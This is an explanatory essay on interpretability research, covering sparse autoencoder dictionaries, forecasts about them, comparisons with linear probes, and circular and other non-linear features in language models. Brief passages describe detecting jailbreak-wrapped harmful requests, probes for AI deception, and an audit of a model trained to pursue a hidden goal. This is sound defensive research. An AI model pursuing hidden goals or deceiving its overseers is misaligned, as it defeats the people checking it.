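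But the second version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and a random vector of that length would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. Training could therefore still move the directions much closer to features, so this version's success doesn't show that the learned part is meaningless.

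A second experiment tested the 2022 reasoning more directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each, by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The hypothesis was therefore true by construction, and they knew every feature's direction. They also gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent types reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

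This test may be harder than the real problem. Recovering k active features out of m takes an estimated k log(m/k) dimensions. That is about 102 for the artificial data, which had only 100, and about 980 for a Gemma dictionary with 160 of 73,728 entries active, well below the 2,304 available. The comparison is rough, because the formula leaves out a constant and nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma. On easier artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. The 2022 reasoning therefore works under some conditions, but we can't tell from good reconstruction whether those conditions hold.

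Better measures may help show whether sparse dictionaries recover interpretable features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested dictionaries for the image model CLIP on photographs with known contents. Some of its scores dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and one fell almost to zero. These controls are easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries, in which much of the autoencoder could still learn.

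### Interpretable entries, incomplete lists

The 2022 forecast that the method was possible in toy models but would be very difficult in large ones was recorded in advance, and it has held up fairly well. But it was cautious enough that few results could have contradicted it.

The claim that many dictionary features look interpretable is confirmed. The expectation was only implied, because the 2022 forecast was about finding features, not about how many of them people would understand. The features could have scored poorly in Jermyn's blind ratings, just as removing superposition failed to produce interpretable neurons. This result modestly supports the linear representation hypothesis. The strongest evidence comes from abstract features that change the model's output in the way their labels suggest, because neither single words nor patterns in the text can easily explain them.

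The claim that a dictionary lists the features a model uses has failed for the dictionaries built so far. Their entries change with the dictionary's size and random starting point, and the labels often describe far more than the entries detect. A list of single directions also cannot capture a feature that needs two dimensions, such as a circle of weekdays, in one entry. It is not known whether a better algorithm could produce the full list. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

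This failure is weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial activations as sums of feature directions, so the hypothesis was true of this data, and most of the autoencoders still failed to recover those directions.

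## Forecasts that dictionary features would beat simpler methods

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. From 2024, researchers increasingly asked whether dictionary features perform any practical task better than a simpler method, such as a linear probe or ordinary retraining. A few people gave probabilities before the results were known.

Templeton and colleagues made a modest case for their method when they found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to a blog post, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, they argued that researchers need to train a dictionary only once per model, after which each use takes little compute, and that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for. A linear probe finds only the concepts its training data is labeled for. Neither advantage implies that a dictionary feature would detect a known concept more accurately than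 a probe.

### Ten probabilities for one paper

On 5 May 2024, shortly before that paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. In the table, p is the probability Casper gave each forecast. The last two columns show how each forecast scores under two methods.

| What the paper would do | p | Did it? | Casper's score for the paper | Squared error of the forecast |
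|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the texts that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its dictionary and beat standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Show that running a model through its dictionary removes abilities it shouldn't have | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
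| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the dictionary's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Use the dictionary to detect unusual inputs | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
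| Total | | | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Casper was confident about the first three because researchers had already published similar results. The others mattered more because most would have required the dictionary to compete with another method. For example, a dictionary would have had to detect unusual inputs better than an autoencoder without sparsity.

Casper's rule gives the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability Casper had assigned to that thing. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven omissions subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Equivalently, the probabilities add up to 3.74 expected accomplishments, 0.74 more than the three that happened.

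The Brier score, the average of the last column, is about 0.022, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Forecasts can be accurate even when the paper they are about is disappointing. Casper's rule compares the paper's results with expectations, while the Brier score measures how close the forecasts were to what happened. If someone gives each of ten surprising results a 10% chance and none of them happens, the paper is one result short of expectations, but each forecast was off by only 0.1, for a Brier score of 0.01. A reader compared Casper's verdict to a company's shares falling after it reports a smaller profit than investors expected.

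Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. But −0.74 was an unremarkable result by Casper's own probabilities. If the seven less likely items were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33.

A forecaster who holds these views should expect to see such a paper about one time in three.

Casper's registered predictions were accurate, but they have little bearing on what dictionaries can do. He was predicting the contents of a paper, and a "no" could mean that Anthropic never tried. Someone who assumed the paper would resemble earlier ones would also have got all ten right.

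### A longer deadline and a second set

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, hosted the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder). Results from anyone in the field counted if they came by 26 May 2025 and involved a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator presumed that the answer was no, invited anyone who disagreed to make the case, and resolved the question as No on 2 June. The first three accomplishments had already been achieved, so a Yes required five of the remaining seven, and the No is compatible with the field having achieved as many as four of them.

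In October 2024, Casper published eight new forecasts about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The highest was a 60% chance that the paper would demonstrate finding and fixing a harmful behaviour about as well as fine-tuning or methods for making a model forget. The other seven ranged from 10% to 20%. In May, Casper had given a similar achievement a 25% chance, but that forecast covered only Anthropic.

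Rohin Shah, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected to the phrase "next paper". Shah wrote that the team would probably publish a good result on any one of the eight straight away. It might also publish a paper with no applications or with negative results. Shah recommended forecasting what would happen by a fixed date instead. Casper replied that the probabilities added up to 1.65 accomplishments, which did not seem excessive for one paper, but promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well.

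Five months later, Shah's team did publish negative results. If that report was the "next paper", it did none of the eight things and scores −1.65 by Casper's rule, while the forecasts get a respectable Brier score of 0.066. But another reader had taken Casper to mean the next big, newsworthy paper, and thought such a paper wouldn't be a negative result. On that reading, the report doesn't count. Casper does not appear to have scored the set, so the outcome is undecided.

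Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, had posted a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether sparse autoencoders or a similar method would beat baselines (simpler or more established methods) on a practical task within a year. In October 2024 the site's forecast was 63%. Casper, although a critic of the field, called this surprisingly low.

It is unclear how Metaculus resolved the question, and that year's research does not clearly settle it. Adam Karvonen and others had reported that, when labelled data were scarce, removing dictionary features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). A lenient judge could count that as a Yes, but it might also be rejected as too artificial, as DeepMind's researchers later did.

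### Probes with too little data, or bad data

The most extensive comparison came in February 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising basketball players by name and telling front-page headlines from others.

For each task, they trained an ordinary linear probe on activations from Gemma-2-9B and a second probe on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose strengths differed most between the two kinds of text.

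Researchers had good reason to expect the dictionary to help when data are scarce. When there are far fewer labelled texts than the 3,584 numbers in each activation, many weighted sums of those numbers fit the training texts perfectly but fail on new ones. If the dictionary has an entry for the right concept, a probe that can use only a few entries should be more likely to use that entry.

To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding dictionary probes to five standard methods would improve the test results of someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. These data are separate from the training and test data. Choosing by test score would have rewarded lucky results. Kantamneni and Engels describe making this mistake in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Dictionaries seemed to win on some noisy datasets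 until the two researchers chose methods by validation score.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The difficult conditions were the real test:

| Condition | How they created it | Did dictionary probes help on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No |
| Unbalanced data | From 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No |
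| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered | No, they were often worse |

In the tests with wrong labels and with shifted data, validation scores would have poorly predicted test scores, so the researchers compared one dictionary probe directly with one linear probe.

A dictionary entry for living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French sentences its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the entry did not respond to the French phrase. A probe that relies on this entry will therefore do worse when the data shifts from English to French. The problem does not affect every entry, since Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to several languages.

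### An advantage that mostly disappeared

In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that dictionary features were slightly better than raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. They trained a classifier on each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they used the maximum of each number in the raw activations.

This baseline is weak if features are directions that combine many of the activation's numbers. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, −0.8) and is present at strength 1 in the first word of a text but absent from the second, so the two activations are (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 0). A dictionary entry for the feature has strengths 1 and 0, so its maximum is 1. Taking the maximum of each raw number separately gives (0.6, 0), which loses the −0.8 and reduces the dot product with the feature's direction from 1 to 0.36.

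Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. Dictionary probes that used only the last word's activation beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Dictionary probes that used each feature's maximum activation over the whole text beat last-word baselines on 19.6%, but only the dictionary probes had access to every word in that comparison. When the researchers added a baseline that learns which words to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

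Dictionaries also seemed good at finding faults in data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of these labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. However, an ordinary linear probe could also pick out the sentences with suspect labels.

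The CoLA result still partly supports dictionaries. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single dictionary entry was more accurate than either a 128-entry probe or the linear probe. The linear probe was clearly the worst of the three, probably because it was trained on faulty labels, whereas the dictionary was trained without labels. But all three were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the single entry must have done somewhat worse than the others on the correctly labelled sentences.

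Across eight types of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer types performed slightly better in probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" such as reconstruction, and had not learned much from it.

### Detecting harmful requests

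On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported their own test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on different datasets with new jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

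Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, including on the new material. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. About 20 entries together fitted it well and worked on similar requests, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new material. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had predicted the opposite for high-quality dictionaries. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

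Part of the problem was the autoencoder's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals also did worse on the new requests. The reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent that a linear probe could read from the original activations.

The comparison slightly favored the linear probe, because it was trained on data that the dictionary had made easy to clean up. In an early version, one of the dictionary features that best separated the two kinds of request responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes.

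The prediction that dictionary features would make better probes in difficult conditions is implied, because neither team published a dated forecast. Both teams say they expected this, and they had less reason to invent an expectation that failed than one that succeeded. The prediction failed for the dictionaries they tested. After this and similar results elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still considered them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

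### Steering, forgetting and finding hidden goals

Dictionaries had similar trouble in other tasks. Smith and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Wu and others, as a negative result on steering. They also cite a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat dictionary probes at detecting deception. Kantamneni and colleagues describe an experiment by Eoin Farrell and others, who tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the values of related features. Their method was less effective than existing ones.

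*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes strengthening dictionary features involved in refusal. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks, including ones spread over several messages, but its scores fell on many other tests, even for harmless inputs. This result is close to the one Casper had given a 60% chance, and it shows why Casper insisted on a comparison with other methods.

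Dictionary features looked more promising for exploration. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. But Marks later listed this among the tasks where dictionary methods had seemed to be the best available until someone tried a stronger baseline, in this case semantic search, which looks for passages by meaning.

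Marks had a similar experience with a classifier that wrongly relied on people's gender. Marks and others reduced the bias by turning off gender-related features. This required no labelled data that separated gender from the intended concept, whereas a linear probe for gender would have needed such data. But deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but that the argument for using features when suitable labels don't exist still stood.

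By June 2025, some researchers were recommending this division of labour. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues for using dictionaries to find concepts nobody has specified and against using them to act on concepts people already know.

### Why losing to a linear probe is not evidence against linearity

A linear probe succeeds by finding a direction. If it detects harmful requests almost perfectly and keeps working on new jailbreaks, harmful intent is easy to read linearly from the activations, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. The dictionary's failure shows that the autoencoder did not isolate that direction in a few entries. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples of the concept.

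One reader of the DeepMind report pointed out another disadvantage of dictionary probes. Each dictionary entry is already a linear probe with a cutoff, so a probe that adds up several entries is also a linear probe, apart from the cutoffs. It can outperform an ordinary linear probe only if limiting it to a few entries keeps it from learning accidental patterns, and this benefit outweighs the information the autoencoder loses.

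Even a perfect dictionary could lose. Suppose the model has no single feature for harmful intent, but the concept is the sum of 100 independent features of equal strength. A linear probe can point along the sum of all 100 directions. A probe limited to 20 dictionary entries can add up only 20 of the features, and the correlation between that total and the full sum is

√(20/100) ≈ 0.45.

In this example, the dictionary probe does much worse even though every feature is linear and the dictionary lists them all correctly. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* made this argument, and added that the relevant feature might exist at a different layer from the one the researchers used for every task. Another commenter agreed in principle but doubted that changing the layer would make a big difference.

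Marks concluded more broadly from the same possibility that the experiments tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That might be false even if the dictionary were complete and every entry made sense. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the dictionary lacked the right concept. Either harmful intent was not one of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoder had failed to find it. Only the second would be a fault in the autoencoder, and neither would refute the linear representation hypothesis.

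The reader who had pointed out the handicap also suggested a way to separate the two explanations. The model might have a concept very close to harmful intent, but with a slightly different boundary from the one used by the people who wrote the labels. Researchers could test this by using dictionary features to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of the human labels. If the features predicted refusals well but the labels badly, the dictionary would have captured the model's concept and the labels would have been the wrong target.

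Results on artificial data show that the algorithm alone can cause the gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a benchmark on which an autoencoder began with an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 combines specificity and sensitivity, as Anthropic uses those terms, into one number, and 1 is perfect.) Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97, so the features could be read linearly. Claude, working mostly on its own, raised the autoencoder's score to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, partly by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper. This only matched the probes, and because Claude tuned the autoencoder to this benchmark, the gain may not carry over to real language models.

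## Circular and multidimensional features

Probes, steering vectors and dictionary entries all work with single directions, which fits the 2022 definition that gives each feature its own direction. If every feature fits that definition, none should need a two-dimensional plane. The two truth directions and the refusal cones do not settle whether this is true, because one-dimensional features could produce both. In May 2024, researchers at MIT reported a clearer exception. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

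Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, took the hypothesis to mean that all representations in large language models are one-dimensional lines. This is stronger than the 2022 claim that linearity is widespread. Nobody appears to have predicted that every feature would be one direction, so that claim counts as an implied expectation.

### When two dimensions make one feature

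Two one-dimensional features can together produce a two-dimensional pattern in the activations, so such a pattern alone does not refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. For example, a model might store latitude along one direction and longitude along another. Plotted together, they would fill a plane, but they could still be treated separately without losing information.

The published version of the paper, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates can split it in either of two ways:

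- into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are;
- into two sets of points that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would split like this if each breed had its own direction.

A continuous circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, so they are not independent, and a straight line meets the circle in at most two points. Seven separate points, one for each weekday, are less clear-cut, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how irreducible a feature is instead of giving a yes or no. For the weekdays in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation tested, and no narrow band across the plane contained more than 48% of the points. Most other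 groups of features looked more reducible on both measures.

Engels and colleagues found the circle of days of the week with sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's dictionary had only two entries for a circle, both would have to be active for almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder should learn many entries spread around the circle, with similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore sorted the entries of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the shapes. Days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, and days and months also did so in Mistral 7B.

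Engels and colleagues spotted these circles by eye. The automatic measures then ranked the three GPT-2 clusters 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000, which supports the choice, but nobody could interpret many of the other high-scoring clusters. The researchers did not know whether they were failing to understand other multidimensional features or whether there were few to find.

### Adding days by turning

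Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at an angle of 2πk/7 on a circle of radius one. Its coordinates are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The last column of the table shows the dot product of each day's vector with Tuesday's vector, which a linear probe for "Tuesday" could compute.

| Day | k | First coordinate | Second coordinate | "Tuesday" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
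| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.22 |

To add n days, we turn the point (x, y) by the angle θ = 2πn/7, which gives

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

For two days after Saturday, cos θ is −0.22 and sin θ is 0.97. The first coordinate becomes 0.22² + 0.97², which is 1 apart from rounding, and the second becomes 0. These are Monday's coordinates, so the calculation wraps around the end of the week without a separate step.

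One coordinate is not enough for this, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. Adding two days should change it to −0.90 (Thursday) if the starting day is Tuesday, but leave it at 0.62 (Tuesday) if the starting day is Sunday.

We could view the circle from a different angle so that all seven days had different values along one line. But no linear rule could then add a day. Such a rule multiplies each value by a constant and adds another constant, and after seven steps every day must be back where it started. The rule therefore can't stretch or shrink the gaps between days, so the multiplier has to be 1 or −1. If it is 1, the days keep moving the same way and never return. If it is −1, every day returns after two steps, which would make Wednesday the same as Monday. A network could still number the days along a line and subtract 7 when the total gets too high, but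 this takes an extra, non-linear step. (The circle doesn't make the whole calculation linear either, because the size of the turn depends on the number of days in the question.)

A probe for Tuesday still separates it from the other six days at any cutoff between 0.62 and 1, so a researcher who tested only for Tuesday would think it was an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

Steering by adding Tuesday's vector to Friday's would give (−0.28, 0.35), which is less than half as long as either vector and points exactly halfway between Wednesday and Thursday.

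### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering all 49 combinations for days and all 144 for months.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

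To test whether the two larger models use their circular features, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activation for the starting day or month. They then replaced its position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about that other day or month. The circle intervention usually worked better than replacing the five dimensions in which the activations varied most.

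The experiment averaged out the rest of the activation to disable any backup copies of the day. It therefore shows that the circle is enough for the model to determine the starting day, but it doesn't rule out other sources of that information.

The trained probe might have imposed a circle on the data, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on the plane they had found in Mistral's dictionary at layer 8. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means that the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.01 with the dictionary's plane and −2.58 with the trained probe's. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the dictionary's still worked, at −2.32, while the probe's had no effect, at 0.03. The dictionary's plane was apparently more stable across layers than the probe's.

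The prediction that every feature is one direction has failed. The days of the week lie in order around a circle, and this order makes arithmetic on days possible. Describing the days as seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a plane would leave their order unexplained.

### Who had expected circles

Researchers had found circular representations before 2024. In 2022, Ziming Liu and others found them in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock. In 2023, Nanda and others worked out how such a network uses them to add, and Adam Yedidia found that GPT-2's vectors for a word's position in the text form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. The first version of the MIT paper described its circles as the first to emerge in a large language model. The published version cites Yedidia and describes the circles only as the first circular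 representations of concepts that such a model had been shown to use.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues speculated that dictionary entries might be pieces of continuous shapes, or feature manifolds. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat up close.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues referred readers who wondered about multidimensional manifolds to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?". Olah wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 update that the team had promised to explain in that appendix how the definition could be extended, but "failed to publish the appendix on this". The reference shows that they had considered the question by 2022, but it isn't a registered prediction, because nobody can check what their answer would have been.

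### Olah's restatement

Olah wrote the July update in response to the MIT paper. The update keeps addition and scaling as the two requirements for a linear representation and drops one-dimensionality.

The scaling requirement limits the shapes that a multidimensional feature can take. Each point on the shape, such as Tuesday on the circle, lies on a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray makes the feature stronger or weaker without changing its meaning. As the feature fades, the whole circle shrinks to a point. Its meaning can change only with the angle. (Olah allows a constant shift of the origin.)

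There are infinitely many rays, none of them special, but each behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. This is why probes and steering vectors can work on a circle. Olah therefore argued that earlier successes with these methods, including the Othello result, were evidence for addition and scaling.

The update left open whether to add a third requirement, approximate linear access, which Garg and colleagues later studied separately.

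Olah suggested using continuity to distinguish a true multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single continuous feature. The published MIT paper reports a similar test in Mistral, where "very early on" a given day was closer to the day before and "very late on" was closer to the day after.

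### Clarification or accommodation

There is a good case that the restatement only clarified what the authors had meant. The unpublished appendix suggests that they did not think multidimensional features would refute their view. Their reason for expecting addition, that networks consist mostly of weighted sums, also applies to planes as well as lines. Yao and colleagues likewise consider the weekday circle compatible with linearity, because linear maps preserve both planes and lines.

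Engels and colleagues agreed too, so they changed "Linear" in their title to "One-Dimensionally Linear". Their replacement for the 2022 formula is still a sum, but each term can have several dimensions. They call it stricter than the original, because the 2022 formula lets anyone rewrite a circle as two one-dimensional features, its coordinates.

However, the 2022 text says each feature has "a corresponding representation direction", and a circle has no single direction. The restatement came two months after a result that conflicted with this wording, and it removed exactly the conflicting part. If the circles had turned out not to exist, the old definition would presumably have stayed, and people would have counted their absence as a successful prediction.

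By the rule used here, the restatement is an accommodation, though a candid one. The update credits the MIT paper with exposing the confusion, and Olah was "not at all confident" that the new definition would last. He also cited *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos's book on how mathematical definitions improve when counterexamples force revisions. By Lakatos's stricter standard for scientific theories, the restatement would also have to predict something new.

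The restatement rules some things out. A network would violate scaling if it gave the same direction two different meanings at different lengths, and it would violate addition if its vector for "French" changed whenever a review was favourable. Olah wrote that such a failure would send researchers "back to the drawing board", whereas multidimensional features would require little change to their work and might make it easier.

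The weekday results fit the scaling requirement. In GPT-2, the circle gets wider as the feature gets stronger, so the complete shape is closer to a cone. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended on the angle. But the circles were known before the restatement, so they can't count as a successful prediction.

### The strong feature hypothesis

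Lee and colleagues credit the distinction between the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Smith argued in 2024 that many researchers were implicitly relying on an even stronger view, that everything a network does consists of operations on linear features, each of which stands for one concept that people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith thought the evidence supported only the weak version, because finding many linear features doesn't show that there is nothing else.

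Smith argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it anywhere. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first led to better positions on average. We could say that it knows the first move is better, but it need not contain a feature for the reason. Smith also doubted that concepts divide naturally into simple units. A model needs six features to represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a large enough dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each coloured shape.

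The chess argument works against the idea of a complete catalogue. It is weaker against the claim that all features are linear, because whatever the program stores during its search, such as the score of a position, could still lie along a direction. The circle is better evidence against that claim, if "linear" means one-dimensional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* similarly calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well.

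Smith also noticed how easily people could protect the hypothesis from such evidence, either by adding complications, as astronomers once added epicycles to planetary orbits, or by defining "feature" more vaguely. This is why Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the feature and setting it covers.

Whether the weekday circle counts as a linear feature depends on how the days are labeled. If the label is the day's name, a linear probe with seven outputs, one for each day's direction, always gives the correct day the highest score, so the feature is linear. If the label is the day's number from 0 to 6, the best weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates explains only about 66% of the variation in that number. Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle among the known counterexamples, but it satisfies their proposed definition when the labels are day names. Their remedy therefore works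 only if researchers also choose the labels before they see the shape.

### Storing a sequence by size

In August 2024, Csordás, Manning and colleagues published a harder case for the restatement. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* described small networks that distinguish meanings by a vector's length instead of its direction.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single activation as its memory. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30. They first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. The largest networks worked this way. The smallest ones added the symbols' vectors together, scaling each vector by an amount that depended on its position.

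Take two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The network can read the larger number, output A, and subtract (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

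No linear probe can read the second symbol in this example. The two numbers always add up to 1.11, so the first determines the second. The first number is 0 or 0.01 when the sequence starts B, B; 0.10 or 0.11 for B, A; 1.00 or 1.01 for A, B; and 1.10 or 1.11 for A, A. As it rises, the second symbol alternates between B and A, so no single cutoff separates the two symbols.

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts. They used each one to change one or more symbols in the network's memory, then checked whether the network repeated the intended sequence. The table shows the success rates for networks with different numbers of entries in their activations.

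| Account of the memory | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the networks with 64 entries, only the account based on scale works. Edits based on it also succeed in the largest networks, which clearly have linear subspaces, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network relies on scale. The evidence for the small networks is stronger because both linear accounts failed there. Linear and ordinary non-linear probes that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed, while probes that read and removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

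This contradicts both the strong version of the hypothesis and the restatement's scaling requirement, since shortening a symbol's vector changes the symbol's position in the sequence, not its strength. The symbols' vectors still add together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* discussed a similar trick for packing two numbers into one, encoding the first in coarse steps and the second in the small gaps between them. Elhage and colleagues thought that models were "unlikely to pervasively use" such compression. The recurrent network results don't refute this prediction, because the small networks used scale to store information when they were short of space, and bigger ones found linear solutions.

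Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the networks behind current language models, but suspected that the same pressure could arise there, because these models store so many features in relatively few dimensions. An onion code could survive the repeated rescaling of activations to a standard length in transformers, which is commonly thought to favour directions over lengths. Rescaling (1.01, 0.1) changes both numbers by the same factor and so preserves the ratio that the code depends on. A better reason for doubt is that peeling takes many steps and gives access to the items only in order, which Csordás and colleagues acknowledge makes onion codes unsuitable as general storage. The prediction is undecided for language models, since most methods look only for linear structure.

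### Curves in language models

Work since 2025 has found shapes more complicated than circles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives text in chunks of varying length.

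Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the count is represented along a single direction. Height increases steadily along a corkscrew, so a linear probe can likewise predict how far along it a point is, even though height alone doesn't describe the turns.

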